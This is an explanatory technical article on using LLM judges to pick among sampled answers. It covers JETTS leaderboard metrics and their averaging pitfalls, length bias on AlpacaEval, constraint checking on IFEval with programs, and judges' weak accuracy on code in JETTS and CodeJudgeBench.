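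recovery = (h − h_random) / (1 − h_random)

Here h_random is −0.69, and (−0.33 + 0.69) / 1.69 gives 0.21 again. Setting h to zero gives the recovery that a judge needs just to match the greedy answer. It varies enormously:

| Generator and dataset | Random | Greedy | Oracle | Recovery needed to match greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math 7B, GSM8K | 91.65% | 95.15% | 97.88% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval+ | 81.52% | 86.59% | 93.90% | 41% |
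| Llama-3.1 8B, MATH | 21.98% | 24.70% | 53.47% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, AlpacaEval | 56.76% | 52.01% | 76.52% | −24% |

A judge that recovers 30% of the gap would be useful for Llama on MATH and harmful for Qwen-2.5-Math on GSM8K. Users therefore can't choose between a judge and greedy decoding from a recovery figure alone, such as the 21.0% that Landesberg reports for a GPT-5 judge on chat prompts.

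In the last row of the table, for Qwen-2.5 72B on AlpacaEval, a random choice among the model's candidates beats its greedy answer by almost five points, so random choice has an h of 0.19. Every judge's h includes this gain, so a judge can do worse than random choice and still have a positive h. Skywork-Critic 8B, for example, scored 55.98%, which is worse than random choice, and has an h of +0.16 but a recovery of −0.04.

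Song and colleagues also found a higher win rate for sampled answers than for greedy ones on AlpacaEval, the exception among their benchmarks. In JETTS, Qwen-2.5 32B shows the same pattern, but the two Llama models do not. Answer length may explain much of the difference. On the length-controlled win rate, Qwen-2.5 72B scores 47.18% with the greedy answer and 48.56% with a randomly chosen sample, so the gap shrinks from 4.75 points to 1.38.

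Across JETTS, the greedy answer is a harder baseline to beat than random choice. It scores higher in 37 of the 44 combinations, ties in one and scores lower in six.

### The leaderboard, and what the averaging does to it

A judge's place on the leaderboard depends on the plain average of its h values over the 44 combinations:

| Selector | Average h |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
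| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 |
| Greedy answer | 0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

All ten judges beat random choice, but four did worse on average than the greedy answer. The best judge captured less than a fifth of the available gain. Skywork-Critic 70B and SFR-Judge 70B each did worse than the greedy answer in seven of the 44 combinations.

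These judges and generators date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current judge can do. The benchmark is still in use, and *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that the answers picked by one newer judge, FARE-20B, beat the greedy answer with every generator and dataset in the paper's tests.

The reward model in the table is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, judging by its scores on the individual datasets. Picking the best of the three reward models for each combination would raise the average to 0.170, level with the two leading judges, but a user can't know in advance which one to pick. The large judges therefore do lead the reward models in this test, but the lead is not very secure.

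The order of the top two judges means even less. SFR-Judge 70B had the higher h in 26 combinations and Skywork-Critic 70B in 16, with two ties, yet Skywork-Critic has the higher average. In the Qwen-2.5-Coder example, only 12 problems separate the greedy answer from the oracle, so each problem changes h by 1/12, or 0.083. If SFR-Judge 70B had picked correct answers for 141 of the 164 problems there instead of 138, it would have ranked first overall.

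No other combination has a gap that small. For Llama-3.1 8B on MATH, the oracle gets 381 more problems right than the greedy answer, so one problem changes h by less than 0.003. Both combinations count equally in the average, so luck on some datasets affects the leaderboard far more than luck on others.

Averaging h also gives a percentage point more weight when the gap between the greedy answer and the oracle is small. With Qwen-2.5 72B on GSM8K, the gap is 2.20 points, so a one-point gain adds 0.45 to h. With Qwen-2.5 32B on AlpacaEval, the gap is 28.77 points, so the same gain adds 0.03. This weighting can be justified, since a point is harder to gain when few are available. But someone who wants the most correct answers would weight every point equally, which reverses the order of the top two judges. SFR-Judge 70B gained 3.7 points on average over the greedy answer, and Skywork-Critic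 70B gained 3.4. Dividing these by the average gap of 17.0 points gives 0.22 and 0.20.

The reversal happens because SFR-Judge 70B did best relative to its rival on MATH and AlpacaEval, where the gaps are wide, and worst on MBPP+, where most gaps are narrower.

Because h can fall below −1, a few bad results can also lower an average considerably. Prometheus-2 7B averages −0.175 over the 44 pairwise results, and about a fifth of that comes from its −1.58 with Qwen-2.5-Coder. (The leaderboard gives this judge −0.107 because its single ratings did better.) Similarly, half of random choice's average of −0.193 comes from six of the 44 combinations, those with Qwen-2.5-Math and Qwen-2.5-Coder, whose greedy answers are much better than their samples. Random choice averages −0.11 over the other 38.

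### More candidates make h look worse

The oracle's score rises with the number of candidates, while the greedy answer's score stays the same. A judge that picked equally good answers from a larger pool would therefore get a lower h.

With Llama-3.1 8B on MATH, SFR-Judge 70B scored 36.71% when it chose among ten finished answers, and the oracle scored 53.47%, giving h = 0.42. In the better of two versions of beam search, the same judge scored 40.48%, but the oracle could pick from the whole search tree and scored 93.28%. The judge's h therefore fell to 0.24 even though its score rose.

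The oracle's score is also too high an upper bound when there are that many answers to pick from. The mathematics trees held 945 finished solutions on average, and the grading checks only the final answer. Some of those solutions will have reached the right number through faulty reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues warn that the oracle's score may be a severe overestimate.

Recovery has the same weakness because it uses the same oracle. Neither measure should be compared between an experiment with four candidates and one with ten, and neither can be used to decide how many samples to draw. That decision requires looking at how the judge's own score, p_judge, changes as the number of candidates grows. The score can only rise or stay level with a perfect selector, but Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat it as an open question whether more sampling always helps an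 imperfect one or whether there is a best number of samples.

### Top-1 accuracy and pairwise accuracy

Published results on judges use several other measures, and the same set of choices can look excellent or poor depending on which one a paper reports. These are the figures for SFR-Judge 70B and Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval+:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | Judge's score minus the greedy answer's score | −2.44 points |
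| Normalised helpfulness | Raw gain as a share of the oracle's gain | −0.33 |
| Recovery | The same share, measured from random choice | +0.21 |
| Top-1 accuracy | How often the judge picks a best candidate | About 90% |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often the judge prefers the better of two candidates | Needs the individual verdicts |

Raw gain is the easiest measure to interpret because it is the change users would experience, but it doesn't show how much improvement was possible. A gain of two points is close to the maximum possible for Qwen-2.5 72B on GSM8K but small for Llama-3.1 8B on MATH.

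Top-1 accuracy counts any correct program as a best candidate. The judge scored 90%, choosing a correct program for 138 of the 154 problems that had at least one among their candidates. On the same measure, the greedy answer scored 92% and random choice 87%. When most candidates are correct, almost any method of choosing has a high top-1 accuracy.

Where answers vary in quality, top-1 accuracy also fails to distinguish choosing a nearly best answer from choosing a poor one. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that picks the second-best gets 0.70, slightly less than the 0.74 that random choice would average, so its recovery is −0.27. If the qualities are instead 0.90, 0.89, 0.40 and 0.30, picking the second-best is nearly as good as picking the best and recovery is 0.96, but top-1 accuracy is zero in both cases.

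Pairwise accuracy is the measure furthest removed from the final choice. Suppose one of ten candidates is correct and the judge prefers it to eight of the nine wrong ones. The judge's accuracy on those nine pairs is 89%, but if the wrong answer that beat the correct one also beats all the others, it wins the round-robin and the user gets a wrong answer. The opposite can happen when nine candidates are correct and one is wrong. The judge may prefer the wrong answer to eight of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 11%, and still return a correct answer if the ninth wins all its comparisons.

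The distinction appears to matter in practice. On RewardBench, a widely used test that measures the accuracy of judges and reward models on fixed pairs of answers, Skywork-Critic 8B trails the 70B version by only 4%. On JETTS, the 8B version scores 0.039 and the 70B version scores 0.177. A developer using only RewardBench would sensibly choose the smaller, much cheaper model. Zhou and colleagues think the way RewardBench forms its pairs contributes to the discrepancy between the benchmarks. The two answers in a pair come from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one from its formatting or style, whereas ten answers from a single model offer fewer such clues.

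## Instruction following: gains on AlpacaEval, little on IFEval

The JETTS judges were reliably useful on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval, the other instruction-following dataset. On AlpacaEval, the nine judges that compared answers in pairs beat the greedy answer with all four generators, so they won in all 36 combinations of judge and generator. On IFEval, they beat it in 14 combinations, tied in two and did worse in 20.

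### One judge on both datasets

The table gives the scores for SFR-Judge 70B, with h calculated for the round-robin.

| Dataset and generator | Random | Greedy | Single rating | Round-robin | Oracle | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1 8B | 26.80% | 27.26% | 29.43% | 40.54% | 55.07% | 0.48 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1 70B | 34.27% | 35.48% | 35.60% | 46.87% | 61.90% | 0.43 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen-2.5 32B | 35.80% | 32.92% | 36.54% | 45.97% | 61.69% | 0.45 |
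| AlpacaEval, Qwen-2.5 72B | 56.76% | 52.01% | 54.54% | 63.69% | 76.52% | 0.48 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.1 8B | 67.79% | 72.83% | 71.80% | 74.68% | 87.80% | 0.12 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.1 70B | 81.21% | 84.29% | 82.72% | 82.99% | 92.42% | −0.16 |
| IFEval, Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.44% | 80.22% | 82.64% | 82.62% | 90.02% | 0.25 |
| IFEval, Qwen-2.5 72B | 83.42% | 83.55% | 84.87% | 85.03% | 92.05% | 0.17 |

Zhou and colleagues report two sets of random baselines for IFEval. The table uses the set reported with their pairwise results, which is 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than the set reported with their single ratings.

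With Llama-3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, the round-robin gained 13.28 of a possible 27.81 points. The same judge gained only 2.17 points when it rated replies one at a time (h = 0.08), because many replies tied for the top rating. On IFEval, the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other for three of the four generators, so the 80 extra judge calls per prompt made almost no difference.

On IFEval, the judge changes the number of prompts passed by only a few. With Llama-3.1 70B, the greedy answer passes on 456 of the 541 prompts, the judge's choice on 449 and the oracle's on 500, so h is −7/44. With Qwen-2.5 32B, the greedy answer passes on 434, the judge's choice on 447 and the oracle's on 487, so h is 13/53. Chance could explain a good part of either difference. None of the nine judges beat Llama-3.1 70B's greedy answer, but they all chose from the same candidates, so this is much weaker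 evidence than nine separate experiments would be.

The baseline explains part of the difference between the datasets. On IFEval, the two Llama models' greedy answers score three to five points above a random choice, which makes them hard to beat. With random choice as the baseline, SFR-Judge 70B recovers 34% of the gap to the oracle for Llama-3.1 8B on IFEval, although its h is only 0.12. Across the four generators, it recovers an average of 42% of this gap on AlpacaEval and 25% on IFEval. So the judge is somewhat able to pick out better IFEval answers, but it is clearly better at choosing AlpacaEval replies.

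### A grader with tastes of its own

AlpacaEval consists mostly of requests with no single correct reply. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to sort the prompts by type. About 24% are requests for facts, 21% for how-to guides, 12% for recommendations and 25% for creative or professional writing. Coding, mathematics and puzzles together make up 13%.

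GPT-4 Turbo is the grader, so the oracle returns whichever candidate GPT-4 Turbo rates highest. A judge with h = 1 on AlpacaEval would match GPT-4 Turbo's preferences perfectly, whether or not those preferences are good.

Length is the easiest such preference to test. The table compares the two leading judges' gains over the greedy answer, in percentage points, on the plain and length-controlled win rates.

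| Generator | SFR-Judge 70B, plain | SFR-Judge 70B, length-controlled | Skywork-Critic 70B, plain | Skywork-Critic 70B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 13.28 | 11.87 | 10.60 | 11.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11.39 | 10.03 | 8.42 | 10.53 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 13.05 | 10.21 | 10.74 | 10.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 11.68 | 8.89 | 9.42 | 10.24 |
| Average | 12.35 | 10.25 | 9.80 | 10.82 |

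SFR-Judge 70B loses about a sixth of its gain to the correction, even though its prompt tells it to ignore length. Skywork-Critic 70B's gain rises slightly after the correction and overtakes SFR-Judge 70B's. Skywork-Critic 70B thus shows no preference for longer answers. Similarly, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models as judges and found a length bias in all of them except one from Skywork.

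For some judges, the length correction removes much more of the gain. With Llama-3.1 70B as the generator, selecting answers with Self-Taught Evaluator 70B raised the plain win rate by 10.21 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 4.23. Every judge still produced a length-controlled gain with every generator, so length cannot fully explain the improvement.

Choosing the longest reply also works poorly by itself. Wu and colleagues tried it on pools of 30 candidates from five Llama models, and the length-controlled win rate averaged 3.5 points lower than with greedy decoding. The longest replies also scored 0.04 points lower on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10 without a length correction.

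Newer judges still have the bias. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested them on RM-Bench, where the worse of two answers is sometimes the more elaborate one. In those cases, accuracy dropped by 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and by 12.9 to 33.1 points for 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for set questions without writing any text.

The length correction doesn't remove other biases that the judge and grader share. Both may favor a confident tone, a tidy structure or a closing offer of further help, and these features would then raise the AlpacaEval score even if the answer were no better.

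### What people preferred

JETTS has no human ratings, so it can't show whether people find the chosen replies more useful. Wu and colleagues ran a small human study on AlpacaEval prompts. Their judge was Prometheus-2 7B, which has the lowest average of the pairwise judges on the JETTS leaderboard. It chose among 30 replies from Llama-2-70B in two ways. In the first, it rated each reply once from 1 to 5. In the second, which can be called consensus selection, it rated each reply using each of the other replies in turn as the reference answer, and the reply with the highest average rating won.

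Four volunteers compared the chosen replies with greedy ones. They also compared replies from a 13B model before and after training on the replies the judge ranked best and worst. Each row of the table covers 60 comparisons.

| Comparison | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-rating choice against greedy | 13 | 36 | 11 |
| Consensus choice against greedy | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Model trained on single ratings against the untrained one | 20 | 33 | 7 |
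| Model trained on consensus ratings against the untrained one | 28 | 26 | 6 |

The first row shows no clear preference. In the second row, a split as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur about 18% of the time if people had no preference. The results after training are much stronger. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 20 to 7 about 2% of the time, and one as uneven as 28 to 6 about once in 5,000. Training with a judge is different from reranking with one, but people can only have preferred the trained models if the judge's choices reflected something that people value.

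Wu and colleagues also checked whether the judges were just matching the preferences of GPT-4o, their grader. They had GPT-4o score 30 answers from Llama-3-8B to each first-turn question in MT-Bench, and compared its ranking with the judges' consensus scores. The rank correlation was only 0.12 for Prometheus-2 7B and 0.14 for the best judge, Llama-3-70B. They conclude that the judges are unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o. That seems right, but the judges that agreed more with GPT-4o also tended to produce larger gains, which would happen whether they agreed because they recognized better answers or because they shared GPT-4o's tastes.

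Subramanian's tests suggest that newer judges agree with people reasonably well. On 313 pairs of MT-Bench answers where people had a clear preference, GPT-5.6 without reasoning chose the preferred answer 83.1% of the time. On 300 responses that people had rated for helpfulness, the ratings of text-writing judges had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.44 with the human ratings. However, the MT-Bench pairs come from different models, and ten samples from one model are harder to tell apart. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* adds that good average agreement with people can hide a judge's quirks.

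Part of the AlpacaEval gain is therefore probably real, but this evidence doesn't show how much of SFR-Judge 70B's 13-point gain with Llama-3.1 8B would remain if people did the grading.

### More candidates, and more room for the judge's tastes

A larger pool of answers allows stronger selection for whatever the judge scores highly, including features unrelated to quality. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the judge's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

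A simple model shows why this need not happen. Suppose that the judge's scores and the true quality of the candidates follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The chosen candidate's quality is then, on average,

ρ × m(N)

standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This maximum is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.04 for thirty. With ρ = 0.12, the average improvement is 0.18 standard deviations with ten candidates and 0.25 with thirty. So even a weak correlation gives a gain, and the gain grows slowly with N and never reverses. Extra candidates do harm only if the correlation breaks down among the highest-scoring answers, for example because the judge badly overrates a rare kind of wrong answer.

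The measured win rates seem to level off rather than fall as candidates are added. Wu and colleagues varied the number of candidates from Llama-2-70B and found that the length-controlled win rate stopped rising at about 20, with both ways of using the judge. But GPT-4o graded the replies here too. If it has the same bias as the judge, replies that exploit that bias will score well with both, and the curve will not show the loss in quality.

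One of their other selectors does seem to have a stylistic bias. It used no judge and returned the reply whose text was most similar to the rest of the pool, as measured by an embedding model (a model that turns a text into a list of numbers). It tended to select longer replies. The length-controlled win rate fell by 1.4 points, while the MT-Bench score, which has no length correction, rose slightly, by 0.03.

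Repeated training optimizes for the judge's ratings much harder than choosing once from a pool does. Wu and colleagues trained models for three rounds on the judge's consensus ratings, and replies grew longer in every round. Quality also improved in the 13B model, the one that people preferred by 28 to 6, whose length-controlled win rate rose from 8.2% to 15.3%. When a simple measure of word overlap replaced the judge, training produced no substantial gain, and performance dropped in the third round. None of these results show that choosing from ten or thirty candidates exploits the judge, though an experiment with human graders and much larger pools might.

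### Constraints that a judge reads past

IFEval checks response length, required keywords and output format, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). Shared tastes cannot help a judge with these checks. Suppose a user asks for a description of a harbour in at least 300 words and without commas. One reply is vivid and runs to 320 words but contains one comma, while a duller reply meets both requirements. IFEval fails the vivid reply, but a judge that reads for quality will probably choose it. To choose correctly, the judge has to count the words and search for commas.

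Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, measured how often selectors miss such failures. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each instruction, and the researchers paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. Because one model wrote both responses, the task resembles reranking. The 444 pairs fall into three groups by the number of constraints that the worse response breaks:

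| Selector | Three or more broken | Two broken | One broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| ArmoRM | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| RewardAgent | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o and the Skywork model, the best single reward model in JETTS, can detect when a response ignores most of its instructions, but when it breaks only one, they score little better than the 50% expected from guessing. IFEval fails an answer that breaks even one instruction, so a selector needs to be good at detecting single violations.

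### Letting a program do the counting

RewardAgent, the last selector in the table, is Peng and Qi's own system. It adds the results of separate checks to the score from ArmoRM, a small reward model. To check constraints, a language model lists those that a program could test and writes a Python script for each. The system runs the scripts on the response, returns any error messages to the model so it can correct the script, and averages the pass/fail results.

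With GPT-4o mini writing the scripts, RewardAgent was 78.0% accurate on pairs with one broken constraint, compared with 59.5% for ArmoRM. To find out whether the scripts were responsible, the researchers replaced them with an ordinary score from GPT-4o mini. Accuracy over all 444 pairs dropped from 75.5% to 60.4%. RewardAgent also chose better answers than ArmoRM from pools of 32 on IFEval, and did better still with only the constraint checker switched on.

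Checking answers with code is fair on IFEval because the prompt states the constraints. Anyone who reads "no commas" can write a test for it, and a checker that covered every instruction correctly would reproduce the benchmark's grading and match the oracle. A general judge that reads each answer without running code lacks this advantage.

Programs are much worse at checking constraints on style or content. In a second paper, *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared three checking methods on the same kind of response pairs, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the language-model checker.

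| Method | Length, format and keywords | Style and content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Program only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Program for the first kind, model for the second | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Scores below 50% are odd for a choice between two responses and probably reflect ties, since a checker that passes or fails both cannot pick one. The language model did particularly badly on length and keywords, which the researchers attribute to a general weakness at counting.

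They then used the combined checker as the reward in training two models. TULU 3 SFT rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9% to 22.0% on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved by almost as much on IFEval, from 59.9% to 75.6%, but fell from 16.6% to 15.5% on AlpacaEval. Obeying countable constraints and writing replies that a language model prefers are evidently separate skills, which makes it less surprising that a judge can be good at recognising one and poor at recognising the other.

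Later work also checks some constraints with code and others with an LLM judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check formatting and wording, and GPT-4o-mini to judge each remaining constraint separately. GPT-4o-mini's scores had an agreement of 0.82 with those of human annotators. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) uses a model to sort constraints into those to check with code and those to put to a judge as yes-or-no questions.

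Asking about constraints one by one doesn't help every judge. Subramanian gave the 14 decision models a checklist of six general questions and three to six written for each prompt. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8.1 to 17.2 points, but the five strongest did not improve significantly. A strong judge may already consider each requirement without being asked, and a checklist doesn't make any judge better at counting.

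People also find broken constraints hard to spot. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) has 842 instructions, each with up to eight responses from a single model. Human judges' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.923 for constraints that a response had followed and 0.744 for those it had broken. Only a quarter of the constraints were broken, which tends to lower the second score, but the difference is still large.

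Checking programs also make mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes prompts with one response that obeys an added constraint and three that do not, and it used both programs and manual checks to verify them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) still found wrong labels among them. One prompt requires the word "aside" in the fifteenth sentence. The response marked correct has it in the fifth note, while a response marked wrong has it as item 15 of a numbered list. The audit also found cases where the label was right but the models voted for a more fluent response that followed the constraint less closely.

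## Coding benchmarks: why judges often chose worse than the greedy answer

The JETTS judges had trouble with code, as they had with IFEval. On BigCodeBench, the nine judges that compared answers in pairs beat the greedy answer in only about half of the 54 combinations of judge and generator, compared with all 36 on AlpacaEval. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of their judges could reliably improve a generator's code.

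### The same judge, up with one generator and down with another

Skywork-Critic 70B, which leads the JETTS leaderboard, had very uneven results on BigCodeBench. The table covers five of the six generators.

| Generator | Random | Greedy | Skywork-Critic 70B | Oracle | h | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28.03% | 31.67% | 37.19% | 56.84% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 32.49% | 34.91% | 40.09% | 58.95% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
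| Qwen-2.5 32B | 44.66% | 45.53% | 46.84% | 65.18% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 46.30% | 46.67% | 47.28% | 60.18% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 41.92% | 45.44% | 43.51% | 62.63% | −0.11 | 0.08 |

With Llama-3.1 8B, the greedy answers solve 361 of the 1,140 problems, the judge's choices 424 and the oracle's 648, so h is 63/287. With Llama-3.1 70B, the greedy answers solve 518, the judge's choices 496 and the oracle's 714, so h is −22/196. The gain of 63 problems is too large to be due to chance. The loss of 22 could be due to chance if there were more than about 120 problems that only one of the two programs, the judge's choice or the greedy answer, solved.

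The two Llama models' results differ because the judge was better at telling the programs apart with the small model. It recovered 32% of the gap between random choice and the oracle with the small model and 8% with the large one. The baseline does not explain the difference, since the two models' greedy answers have almost the same lead over a random choice, 3.6 points for the small model and 3.5 for the large one.

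Skywork's developers trained this judge from Llama-3.1 70B, so it may misread a problem the same way the generator did. Shared misreadings can't fully explain the result, though, since the judge beat the same generator's greedy answers by 3.7 points on HumanEval+. Another possible explanation is that a stronger generator's wrong programs contain subtler faults. The table is consistent with this, but the HumanEval+ results aren't, because there the judge recovered 48% of the gap for Qwen-2.5 72B.

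Across the three coding datasets, Skywork-Critic 70B did worse than the greedy answer in only three of its 18 combinations. The weaker judges lower the averages. Prometheus-2 7B scored below a random choice with all six generators on BigCodeBench, so the features it selected for were slightly more common in programs that fail. Averaged over the nine judges and six generators, h on BigCodeBench is about −0.02, almost the same as returning the greedy answer.

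The other two datasets include some much worse cases. On HumanEval+, h averages −0.76 over the nine judges for Qwen-2.5-Coder, the generator in the earlier example. On MBPP+, DeepSeek-Coder's greedy answers solve 66.1% of the problems and a random choice solves 62.1%. All nine judges did worse than the greedy answers, and eight did worse than random choice. MBPP+ was also the only dataset on which pairwise comparison did not work better than rating answers one at a time.

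### A better prompt, and training that did not carry over

When Zhou and colleagues gave SFR-Judge 8B the coding prompt, which puts correct behaviour first, its average helpfulness fell on all three coding datasets. None of the drops was statistically significant, so the prompt may have made no difference, but it didn't close the gap between coding and instruction following.

Training a model as a judge did not reliably help either. The developers of SFR-Judge 8B and Skywork-Critic 8B both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so comparing these judges with the plain model shows roughly what their training added. Here are five of the 18 coding combinations:

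| Dataset and generator | Greedy | Untrained Llama 8B as judge | SFR-Judge 8B | Skywork-Critic 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Llama-3.1 8B | 63.35% | 61.59% | 58.54% | 64.02% |
| HumanEval+, Llama-3.1 70B | 75.61% | 75.61% | 71.34% | 78.05% |
| MBPP+, Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 71.69% | 71.43% | 69.05% | 70.11% |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1 8B | 31.67% | 30.35% | 32.46% | 33.25% |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1 70B | 45.44% | 43.33% | 42.19% | 42.89% |

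The effect of training varies with the judge and the dataset, but on instruction following the small trained judges were clearly better than the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which includes some mathematics and code but mostly trains judges to recognise good replies to instructions, sometimes at the expense of other skills.

### Two functions that differ on one input

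Suppose the task is to return the length of the longest word in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. One model writes both of these functions:

```python
def longest_a(words):
    best = 0
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > best:
            best = len(w)
    return best

def longest_b(words):
    best = len(words[0])
    for w in words[1:]:
        if len(w) > best:
            best = len(w)
    return best
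```

For the list "fig", "plum", the first function moves `best` from 0 to 3 to 4, and the second moves it from 3 to 4. Both return 4, and they agree on every other non-empty list. On an empty list, the first function skips the loop and returns 0, but the second tries to read `words[0]`, which doesn't exist, and stops with an error. If the hidden tests include an empty list, the second function fails the whole problem.

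To choose correctly, a judge that only reads the code must think to try the empty list and then trace both functions on it without a mistake. The two give the same result on a typical input, which a reader naturally checks first. The functions' names, layout and length don't help either, since one model wrote both.

The judge also cannot learn a simple rule such as "starting from 0 is safer". For a function that finds the largest number in a list, starting from 0 would be wrong, because it would return 0 for a list containing only −3 and −1.

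*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) makes the tracing an explicit step. The model writes several programs, predicts what each would output on a set of test inputs, and returns the program whose predictions match the most expected outputs. The choice still depends on the test inputs, so if no test uses an empty list, both functions above get full marks.

A model that judges one program at a time can accept wrong code or reject correct code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), eight older models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions against their descriptions. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, still accepted half of the wrong functions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found mostly the opposite error in five models, which often rejected correct code, especially when the prompt was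 more elaborate. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs on HumanEval and MBPP, but it rejected more of the correct ones.

A judge that is too lenient or too strict matters less in a pairwise comparison, because the bias affects both programs. But if the judge rates both as correct, or both as wrong, it must choose based on something else, such as readability, which would not distinguish the two functions above.

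Some apparent misjudgements are due to faulty tests. Crupi and colleagues discarded 86 of their initial 460 problems. In 59 of these, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests, and in the other 27, an empty or dummy function passed.

### CodeJudgeBench: choosing between a right and a wrong program

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how often judges recognise correct code. It gives 26 judges 5,352 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The pairs comprise 2,103 solutions to programming problems, 2,409 repairs of faulty programs and 840 test cases. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, and strong models of the time, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, wrote the responses.

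The general models among the judges first write their own solution, then compare the two candidates with it. They can't run code or declare a tie. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score is the average over the two, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for solutions to programming problems.

| Judge | Reasoning model | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
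| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 81.98% | 98.85% | 62.24% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Yes | 79.15% | 98.63% | 56.27% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.89% | 99.06% | 49.34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.23% | 93.52% | 47.77% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Yes | 66.33% | 89.91% | 43.18% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | No | 59.46% | 72.77% | 45.66% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | No | 58.32% | 72.62% | 43.91% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | No | 57.42% | 72.12% | 42.88% |
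| Gemini-2.0-Flash | No | 53.21% | 62.25% | 43.37% |

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, so they can trace a program and check the result. On these pairs, even the worst reasoning model scored 64.2%, higher than the best non-reasoning judge at 59.5%. The non-reasoning group includes two of the 70B judges from JETTS, which helps explain why their choices of code were so uneven.

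Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the strongest judges got them right, so the hard pairs are those that good judges failed on. Scores below 50% are therefore expected on these pairs and don't mean that judges prefer faulty code in general.

The judge's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini-2.5-Pro was right on 90.5% of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's pairs but on only 69.9% of its own. QwQ-32B, a different company's model, showed nearly the same drop, from 88.2% on Claude's pairs to 66.2% on Gemini's. The faults in Gemini's programs therefore seem harder to see, and the drop is probably not caused by Gemini misjudging its own work.

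The gap widens when the judge has to get several comparisons right. In another test, each problem had five candidates, and a judge succeeded only if it preferred a given correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time with Claude-3.7-Sonnet's programs and 42.5% with its own. This test is stricter than real reranking, where a correct program can lose one comparison and still win a round-robin, and where the judge also succeeds if a different correct program wins.

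When judges rated the programs one at a time, they gave both programs in a pair the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs, depending on the judge. QwQ-32B rated the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs and lower in only 7.3%, so most of its failures were ties. With those ties broken at random, it would pick the correct program about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw the two programs together.

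Having judges choose between tests instead of programs would not easily fix the problem, because they also make mistakes about tests. When asked which of two test cases had the correct expected output, Skywork-Critic 70B was right 49.2% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro was right 79.5% of the time.

### What the judge reads besides the code

In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the order of the two programs changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude-3.7-Sonnet tended to choose the second program on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B judged solutions more accurately when the correct one came first, and repairs more accurately when the correct one came second. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the least sensitive to order.

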